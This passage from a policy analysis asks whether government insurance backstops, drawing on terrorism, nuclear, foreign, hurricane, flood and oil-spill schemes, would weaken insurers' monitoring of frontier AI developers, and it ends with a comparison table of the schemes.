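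The hypothetical attacks in the data calls go further, because insurers must estimate their losses from a specified event. Officials can then add up losses across companies that would never show one another their portfolios. An insurer can also discover that it has far more cover in one place than its managers realised. The exercise gives insurers expertise about their own portfolios, which partly answers the worry that Michel-Kerjan and Raschky raised, but it does not show how likely the attack is.

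In August 2026, Carpenter proposed that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Officials would describe an AI disaster, and insurers would estimate what they would have to pay. The exercise does not require a backstop, so Congress could learn how large the uninsured losses might be before deciding whether to create one.

The exercise would be harder to run for AI, and more revealing. An insurer that receives a terrorism scenario can look up which clients have offices near the explosion. If the scenario were a faulty update to a widely used AI model, the insurer would need to know which clients used the model, for what work, and how quickly they could switch it off. Most insurers do not collect this information, and leaving the answer blank every year would put pressure on them to start. They would also have to decide whether policies that do not mention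 AI would pay, since those policies contain most of their exposure to AI agents.

The first estimates would be very rough. Two insurers with identical clients might give estimates that differ tenfold because they read their policies differently. Regulators could also learn from such a gap where disputes were likely to reach the courts.

Officials could adapt the exercise to test safeguards. They might ask insurers to estimate losses from the same failure twice, once if the developer took two days to shut the model down and once if it took ten minutes. Suppose the estimates were $8 billion and $1 billion. Developers, carriers and regulators could then estimate that a fast shutdown would save $7 billion if the failure happened. If the exercise included only one version of each disaster, insurers could complete it without learning anything about precautions.

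### How AI differs from terrorism

The most important difference between terrorism and AI risk is how much control the insured has over it. A building's owner can install barriers and plan evacuations but cannot decide whether terrorists attack. A frontier developer designs the system that may cause the harm, chooses when to release it, and can restrict or withdraw it. An insurer that changed a developer's behaviour could therefore prevent disasters, which a terrorism insurer can seldom do. If a backstop weakened monitoring by the same proportion in both fields, much more safety would be lost in AI.

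The difference is smaller for deliberate misuse. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack can move from a well-guarded model to a careless one, just as a terrorist can choose a softer target. Insurers that covered only some developers would therefore shift some of the danger to the others. But there are far fewer frontier developers than buildings, so an industry-wide safety condition could leave criminals fewer alternatives, though it would not cover freely downloadable models.

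Moral hazard also differs because the Act mostly protects businesses that terrorists might attack, and their owners have strong reasons besides money to keep their staff alive. An AI developer's liability policy pays for harm to other people. The developer may gain from a risky release while others suffer most of the damage, so insurance that removes its liability could encourage more carelessness than terrorism cover does among business owners.

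Terrorism insurers most lack secret intelligence about people who are not their clients, whereas much of what an AI insurer needs to know is in the developer's own test results and incident logs. An insurer can ask for these as a condition of cover, provided it has enough at stake to make the effort worthwhile and the developer cannot get cover elsewhere on easier terms. Some dangers will surprise developers too, but lack of access to information need not hold back AI insurers as much as it held back terrorism models.

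The Act's formula would be a poor fit for AI losses even if its principles were sound. The deductible is 20 percent of an insurer's premiums in the covered lines, which totaled $314.1 billion across the industry in 2024, so a large general insurer has a stake of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Suppose a specialist AI insurer collects $50 million a year in premiums and has sold a developer a $500 million policy. If a disaster used up the policy, the insurer would pay a $10 million deductible and 20 percent of the rest, or $98 million, and the Treasury would pay the other $392 million. A general insurer with $5 billion in premiums would have a $1 billion deductible and would pay the whole $500 million itself. The specialist, which is more likely to have staff who understand AI, would therefore bear less than a quarter of the loss. A fixed minimum retention for each policy would correct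 this, but it would require small carriers to hold more capital.

Certification would also be more difficult for AI losses. To certify an act of terrorism, the Treasury must find that an attacker meant to coerce civilians or influence the government. An AI accident has no attacker, so an AI law could not use that test. To stop delays from holding up claims, the committee-approved House bill would have ruled out certification if the Treasury had not acted within 90 days of announcing a review. APPA reports that the House later loosened the timetable at the Treasury's request. Investigators might need more than 90 days just to establish whether a model's failure caused a loss.

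The terrorism scheme may already cover a few disasters that involve AI. In 2016 the Treasury confirmed that cyber-liability insurance counts under the Act, so the government could reimburse insurers if terrorists used an AI model to attack a power grid and the attack met the other conditions. The developer's own liability is less likely to qualify, because Congress removed most professional liability insurance from the scheme in 2005. For now, the Act could therefore help pay the victims of an AI-assisted attack without protecting the developer's insurer or reducing its incentive to monitor the developer.

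## Whether insurers monitor when a state stands behind them

American terrorism insurers rarely asked clients for security measures, so the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act is a poor test of whether public money weakens inspection. Nuclear power is a better test because insurers have sent engineers into American nuclear plants for decades. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs who pays for a nuclear accident, is also the model that CSIS and other supporters of an AI backstop cite most often.

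### Who pays for a nuclear accident

Each nuclear site must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that private insurers offer. If an accident does more damage than that, every operator in the country pays an equal share of the excess for each large reactor it runs, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 participating reactors, so the shared layer is worth about $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge and the site's own insurance would bring the total to about $16.3 billion. Trout and colleagues put the shared layer at $13 billion, which matches its size in 2020, before an inflation adjustment.

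Operators put almost no money into the shared layer in advance. After an accident they would pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Annual payments are capped because larger bills could ruin some operators. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, tested the accounts of eight nuclear companies and judged a charge of $150 million per reactor unacceptable for all of them. An AI industry pool that collected its money after a disaster would need a similar cap, and victims might wait years for payment.

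Accounts differ on what the government owes above $16.3 billion. Trout and colleagues place government coverage above both private layers. The Congressional Research Service describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as indemnifying operators above the limit, but adds that any payment would need Congress's approval and that the law names no source for the money. Arceneaux and colleagues, in a report written for the NRC to send to Congress, put the federal indemnity for large working reactors at zero.

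In 1957 the government promised a $500 million indemnity on top of the $60 million that private insurers could offer, and Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability at the sum of the two. In December 1975 Congress voted to phase out the indemnity. Cannon (1975), in *H.R. 8631*, a White House memo to President Ford, called this a gradual transfer from government to private sources. Each extra dollar of private protection then reduced the government's share by a dollar, until it reached zero in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor.

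Only a cap on liability and a political commitment remain above the industry's layer. Operators owe nothing beyond the cap. Congress has committed itself to reviewing any accident that exceeds the cap and doing what it thinks necessary for the public, but Arceneaux and colleagues stress that this is neither an indemnity nor a guarantee of funding. If Congress voted no money, the victims would bear the remaining losses, which could be large. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put the damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $90 billion.

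The cap affects an operator's incentives much as a backstop would. Arceneaux and colleagues concede that operators have little financial reason to work harder to prevent a very large release of radiation than a smaller one, because they may owe the same either way.

The federal government still formally indemnifies smaller reactors. A reactor that generates less than 100 megawatts of electricity needs at most $74 million of private insurance, and the government covers damage above that up to a total of $560 million. For this cover, the operator pays a flat fee of $30 a year for each megawatt of heat the reactor is licensed to produce. The operator of a reactor licensed for 250 megawatts of heat would pay $7,500 a year for at least $486 million of public cover.

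### What the liability insurers inspect

One pool, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells all the liability insurance that American nuclear plants carry. In 2019 it had 23 member companies, each taking a fixed share of the losses. Its staff includes engineers, former plant operators and radiation safety specialists. According to ANI's *Engineering*, they inspect plants, review operating incidents and planned modifications, and assess new reactor technologies. WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a broker's interview with one of ANI's engineering directors, presents this early assessment as helping to determine whether a new project goes ahead.

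The engineers also recommend ways to make accidents less likely and less harmful, and gather the information American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) uses to set premiums. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes the inspections as a supplement to those of the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. At least one operator has left ANI's recommendations unresolved for a long time.

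ANI prices by risk, even though it has too few claims to calculate premiums statistically. Its underwriters consider a reactor's type, use, size, location and containment, then apply a credit or charge based on how its operating record compares with those of the other reactors they insure. AI insurers would need to make the same kind of judgment.

The incentive for an operator is weak, though. Size and location affect the premium most, and being more careful changes neither. The premium is also small. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, so even a 10 percent credit would save only $110,000 a year for a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity.

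ANI also rewards safety through refunds. It puts about three-quarters of each premium into a reserve for claims, and ten years later returns part of what is left. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve premiums from 2008. The refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so an operator that prevents a claim shares the saving with every other policyholder.

ANI has focused its inspections on the kinds of losses it pays for. An early conference paper, *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure*, explains that the insurance was originally meant for major accidents, but that claims from workers exposed to radiation in routine operations were becoming a more realistic source of loss. ANI therefore inspected how plants managed such exposure. From 1957 to 2018, ANI and its predecessors paid about $522 million over 243 alleged incidents,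 including about $371 million to investigate and defend claims. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the worst accident in American nuclear power history, accounted for only $71 million of the total.

Insurers would have saved too little from preventing catastrophes to cover the cost of much inspection. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of an accident that damages a reactor core at 5 percent over ten years. If that figure covers the whole American fleet, the chance is about 0.5 percent a year. Suppose every such accident used up a $500 million policy, though Three Mile Island came nowhere near that. The insurers' expected loss would be $2.5 million a year, and inspections that halved the risk would save them $1.25 million a year across the country. If the average accident cost the public $20 billion, the same inspections would save society $50 million a year.

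ANI's engineers therefore have to justify most of their cost in other ways, such as preventing ordinary claims and supplying information for pricing. AI insurers would face the same pressure, since many lawsuits against developers concern intellectual property.

### What happened to private capital

When insurers formed their nuclear pool in 1956, they offered $60 million of cover per site. They had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million. Spreading each policy over many companies would have raised the limit even without federal help. But Congress was also preparing to put $500 million of public money above the insurers' layer and to cap liability, which may also have encouraged insurers to offer more.

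Commercial insurers did not replace the government's indemnity when it was removed. Their 1957 limit of $60 million was worth $546 million in 2019 dollars, more than the actual 2019 limit of $450 million. Instead, the operators replaced the indemnity by promising to share one another's losses. This is some evidence against the idea that a public layer holds back a large supply of insurers' capital. It is better evidence that an industry can take over from the state once it has grown, if the law requires it to.

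ANI's members kept 31 percent of the risk they insured in 1998 and 66 percent in 2019, passing the rest to reinsurers and an operators' mutual. When the limit rose by $75 million in 2017, they kept the whole increase. Arceneaux and colleagues attribute the growing share to larger, more sophisticated members becoming comfortable with nuclear risk. The federal indemnity for large reactors had ended long before 1998, so its removal cannot explain why insurers later grew more confident.

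ANI still depends on a formal backstop for its terrorism cover. Its policies pay for terrorist attacks because the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act reimburses it. If the Act lapsed, ANI would probably replace the separate limits for each site with one limit shared by all its clients, as it did after September 11, 2001, when several members left the pool. For this risk, public reinsurance supports private cover that insurers would otherwise cut back.

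If insurers' inspections improved after the indemnity ended in 1982, the cause could have been the industry-wide changes that followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Regulators tightened their rules, operators founded INPO, and lawyers began to bring many more radiation claims.

### Insurance for the operators' own plants

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual that insures operators against damage to their own property. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring at least $1.06 billion of this cover at each site so that operators could pay to stabilise and clean up a damaged reactor. NEIL is the only company that provides this cover.

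InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries* reports that the rating agency AM Best called NEIL's loss-prevention department specialised and effective, with support from nuclear engineers. However, AM Best was assessing whether NEIL could pay its claims and did not measure how much safer NEIL's inspections made the public.

Neither the liability cap nor any promise by Congress to help accident victims applies to damage to an operator's own reactor, which NEIL insures, so NEIL's success is not evidence that insurers keep monitoring when a state backs them. It does show that a small group of companies can run a mutual with technical expertise, which is encouraging for the proposed AI developers' mutual.

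Nuclear operators also have more to lose from damage to their own property than from lawsuits. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, roughly 14 times what the insurers paid for harm to the public and for litigation, and the operator lost a reactor that had been running for only a few months. A safeguard that protects the public from radiation often protects the reactor too. AI developers' own losses are less closely tied to other people's, since a model that helps a criminal attack a hospital still works afterward.

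### Inspection by other operators

Operators created INPO in 1979 to inspect one another's plants and share what they learned. It is neither an insurer nor a government agency. Trout reports that NEIL requires its members to join INPO. Trout also reports that a utility's top executives once ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, which led to the executives' dismissal.

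This vigilance probably began because the operators had learned from Three Mile Island that one company's accident could turn the public and regulators against them all. Their duty to pay for one another's accidents is a less likely reason, because each owed at most $5 million per reactor when they founded INPO. A company with 17 reactors could now owe $2.8 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Trout lists peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation among the reasons that self-regulation worked.

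A shared layer for AI might therefore add less peer monitoring than its supporters hope. Developers who already expect one company's disaster to bring harsh rules for everyone have a reason to watch their rivals even without a shared layer. For other developers, a moderate bill after an accident may not be reason enough to open their laboratories to competitors.

The shared layer also depends on the liability cap. An ANI representative told a Senate committee in 2002 that very few utilities would accept responsibility for an accident on the other side of the country without a limit on the amount. AI developers would probably demand a cap too. A legislature that wanted them to insure one another might have to accept that nobody would be liable for losses above the cap.

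### Why nuclear inspection survived

Government regulation is the strongest rival explanation for safety at nuclear plants. The NRC licenses each reactor, stations its own inspectors at every working plant, and can order a shutdown. It spends roughly $900 million a year, while the insurers kept about $27 million of their 2017 domestic premiums to cover engineering, administration, taxes, commissions and profit. ANI's engineers may add something useful, but the state already inspects the same plants far more heavily, and the engineers can use the NRC's findings when they judge an operator's record.

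The small number of sites also helps. ANI insured 58 operating power-reactor sites in 2019, so its engineers could know each one well. It has no competitor that could win business by asking fewer questions, and operators cannot lawfully run a large reactor without the cover. Even fewer companies develop frontier AI, but a single insurer for them would probably need both a law allowing carriers to pool their capacity and the compulsory cover that Trout favours.

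The Department of Energy's contractors, by contrast, run federal nuclear facilities under an indemnity that covers their entire liability, up to $16.6 billion per accident, so no private insurer has a stake in their safety. The department can fine them for breaking safety rules, though a non-profit contractor's fines cannot exceed the management fees it earns under its contract. Contractors' staff can face criminal penalties for deliberate violations. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that the indemnity supports safe practices, but it was defending its own scheme and gave no measurement separating the indemnity's effect from that of the fines. Still, the arrangement shows that a government that takes all of the risk has to supply the rules, inspectors and penalties itself.

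Experience with nuclear power suggests that insurers can keep inspecting when the law limits what they and their clients might lose, provided the insurers keep a substantial share of the loss and have no competitors. The American record does not show that they would inspect well without a strong regulator, and no such regulator exists for AI.

### Public terrorism schemes abroad

Several countries charge for public terrorism cover that the United States provides free. They also have more private money to draw on after insurers pay their share and before the state pays. Britain has gone furthest in trying to return risk to the private market.

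Insurers and the British government set up Pool Re in 1993, after Irish Republican Army bombs in London caused reinsurers to withdraw. Pool Re reinsures its member insurers, and the Treasury lends it money if its own funds run out. Pool Re also buys reinsurance from private companies. In 2019, members together bore the first £250 million of losses from an attack, or the first £410 million in a year. Pool Re paid the next £500 million, and private reinsurers paid the next £2.3 billion (Insurance Journal, 2019).

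Under those terms, members would have paid £250 million of the losses from a £4 billion attack, private reinsurers £2.3 billion and Pool Re £1.45 billion. Pool Re had several billion pounds in its fund, so it would not have needed a Treasury loan. The private reinsurance would mainly have protected that fund, and would have directly benefited taxpayers only after a much larger attack or a series of attacks.

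In March 2025, Pool Re (2025) announced that it had raised its private cover from £2.4 billion to £2.75 billion, with more than 60 reinsurers. It said this moved risk from taxpayers to the market. A year later it renewed the same amount with 65 reinsurers, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re renews £2.75bn retrocession programme with 65 reinsurers* (2026). Intelligent Insurer's *Pool Re's retro overhaul pays off with 14% rate cut* reports that the risk-adjusted price fell by 14 percent and that members agreed to keep more of each loss.

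Some risk has therefore returned to private companies, but less than the headline figures suggest. Pool Re's private reinsurance was £2.1 billion in 2018 and had grown by 31 percent by 2026, while British consumer prices rose by about as much, so the real amount hardly changed. The higher retentions are a clearer transfer of risk, because members now lose more before Pool Re pays. The lower price suggests that reinsurers would have sold more, although prices can also fall when capital is plentiful across the market.

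The range of attacks that private companies now cover is more impressive. Reinsurance News reports that the 2026 programme includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and damage from remote digital interference. Most American commercial policies exclude the first four. By pooling many insurers' exposure and taking the first £500 million of losses itself, Pool Re has attracted private capital to risks that individual insurers avoid. An AI pool could likewise offer reinsurers a limited share of catastrophic losses at a price they could revise every few years.

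Pool Re's charges have varied by location, and it has offered small discounts to businesses that take approved security measures. These are better incentives than a free backstop gives. But Parliament still passed a law in 2025 that requires many venues to prepare for attacks and has a public regulator, rather than insurers, check that they do.

France makes insurers include terrorism in property policies. Insurers share large risks through a pool called GAREAT, which buys private reinsurance and has an unlimited state guarantee above it. The pool's rates rise with the insured value of a property, so an owner cannot lower them by improving security. The French scheme has kept cover almost universal, but this does not prove that the guarantee persuaded insurers to offer it, because the law requires them to.

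Germany let businesses choose whether to buy cover. Extremus, a specialist company that insurers founded in 2002, covers properties insured for more than €25 million. Private insurers and reinsurers pay roughly the first €2 billion of losses in a year, and the federal government guarantees a further layer for a fee. Far fewer businesses bought the cover than the founders expected, and the government cut its original guarantee of €10 billion within a few years. An AI scheme that charged a realistic price and let developers decline might also attract few members.

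Australia's public reinsurer has bought private reinsurance since 2009, and the government guarantees up to 10 billion Australian dollars above that. The reinsurer charges insurers most for property in the centres of big cities and least for property in rural areas, which follows the risk of a terrorist attack more closely than a uniform charge would. But a building's owner pays the same with or without barriers, so the charge doesn't reward precautions.

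The schemes in these countries show that a government can charge for a backstop and have private money cover billions in losses before public money does, without driving insurers away. They don't provide a clean test of crowding out, because each country created its scheme after private reinsurers had withdrawn. No one has established whether insurers in these countries inspect clients more closely than American insurers do.

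### Hurricanes, floods and oil spills

Disaster schemes pay claims far more often than nuclear or terrorism schemes, so their effects are easier to see. Florida created its Hurricane Catastrophe Fund in 1993, after Hurricane Andrew. Home insurers must join, and each chooses whether the fund will repay 45, 75 or 90 percent of the insurer's hurricane losses above a retention (the amount it must cover itself), up to a limit. The fund can charge less than private reinsurers because it pays no tax, doesn't need to make a profit, and can borrow after a storm and repay the debt with a levy on most insurance policies in Florida.

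In 2007 Florida let the fund sell insurers about $12 billion of additional cover at well below market prices. Insurers bought most of it and needed less private reinsurance, so the state cover directly crowded out private cover. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fund's advisers warned that it might be unable to borrow enough to pay what it had promised, and the legislature soon began to withdraw the extra cover. An AI backstop that raised its money after a loss would run the same risk.

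A public fund can displace private capital without ending inspection. Florida insurers still check roofs and shutters, partly because they bear the losses below the retention and partly because state law makes them give discounts for features such as shutters and stronger roofs. The fund's own charges depend on where a home is and how well it can withstand wind, and the state must spend at least $10 million a year of the fund's investment income on reducing hurricane damage.

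Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, when private insurers sold almost no flood cover to households. So the programme did not drive them out, but its low prices later made it hard for them to return. Congress had to cancel $16 billion of the programme's debt in 2017. Private insurers have sold more flood cover since lenders had to begin accepting private policies in 2019 and the programme began charging prices that better reflected the risk in 2021.

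Private companies sell most federal flood insurance policies and handle the claims for a fee, but the government bears the whole loss. This resembles the role that Trout and colleagues imagine for carriers in AI catastrophes. The flood programme shows that carriers will keep their sales and claims staff on those terms. It is not evidence that they would study the risk, because federal officials draw the flood maps and set the prices.

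Those officials have nevertheless promoted prevention. Communities must adopt building rules before their residents can buy the insurance, and those that go further earn their residents discounts of up to 45 percent. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which runs the programme, estimates that buildings that meet its standards suffer about 80 percent less flood damage each year. The agency has an interest in a high estimate, but the comparison suggests that a government can attach safety conditions to public cover and reduce damage. Flood rules are easier to write than AI rules, however, because an inspector can measure the height of a floor, and that height will still protect the house in 20 years.

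Public help can also reduce how much insurance people buy. In *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Flood Insurance?*, Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018) found that people bought smaller flood policies after the government gave grants to disaster victims in their area, although about as many people stayed insured. This is empirical evidence of charity hazard, but it concerns households, so it is a weak guide to how much a large company would cut its cover.

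The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for clean-up and damage when a spiller is unknown, cannot pay or has reached its liability limit. It does no monitoring of its own, and most of its money comes from a flat tax on oil, which has been nine cents a barrel in recent years. A company with modern tankers and well-trained crews pays the same rate as a careless one.

Even so, tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after Congress strengthened the fund in 1990. The same law phased out single-hull tankers, raised shipowners' liability and made them prove that they could pay. Shipowners' mutual insurers, which pay before the fund does, also inspect ships. The fund could charge a flat tax without ruining safety because regulators, courts and private insurers gave shipowners the incentive to be careful that the tax did not. A free or flat-rate AI backstop would need similar regulation,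 liability and private insurance, most of which does not yet exist.

| Scheme | Charge for public cover | Private money ahead of the state | Evidence on capital | Evidence on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US reactors | None, since no formal public cover remains | About $16.3 billion | Operators replaced the federal indemnity; insurers' limit per site fell slightly in real terms | Regular inspections, alongside heavy public regulation and peer review |
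| Small US reactors | Flat rate by heat output | Up to $74 million | Public cover far exceeds the required insurance | ANI inspects, but the public fee does not reward care |
| Britain | Varies by location | Members' retentions, Pool Re's fund and £2.75 billion of reinsurance | Retentions rose; real reinsurance hardly changed after 2018 | Small security discounts; a separate law regulates venues |
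| France | Rises with insured value | Insurers' pool and private reinsurance | Cover almost universal, but compulsory | Price does not reward security |
| Germany | Fee for a limited guarantee | Roughly the first €2 billion | Few buyers; guarantee later cut | No measured effect |
| Australia | Varies by location | Insurers' retentions, public reinsurer's fund and private reinsurance | Private reinsurance bought since 2009 | Price does not reward security |
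| Florida hurricanes | Varies by location and building | Insurers' retentions | Cheap cover displaced private reinsurance after 2007 | Inspections and discounts continued, partly by law |
| US floods | Below risk for decades, now closer to it | None on federal policies | Private market grew as prices and lending rules changed | Officials set building rules; insurers mainly sell policies and handle claims |
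| US oil spills | Flat tax per barrel | Shipowners and their insurers, up to a liability limit | No measured displacement | None by the fund; regulators and mutuals inspect ships |
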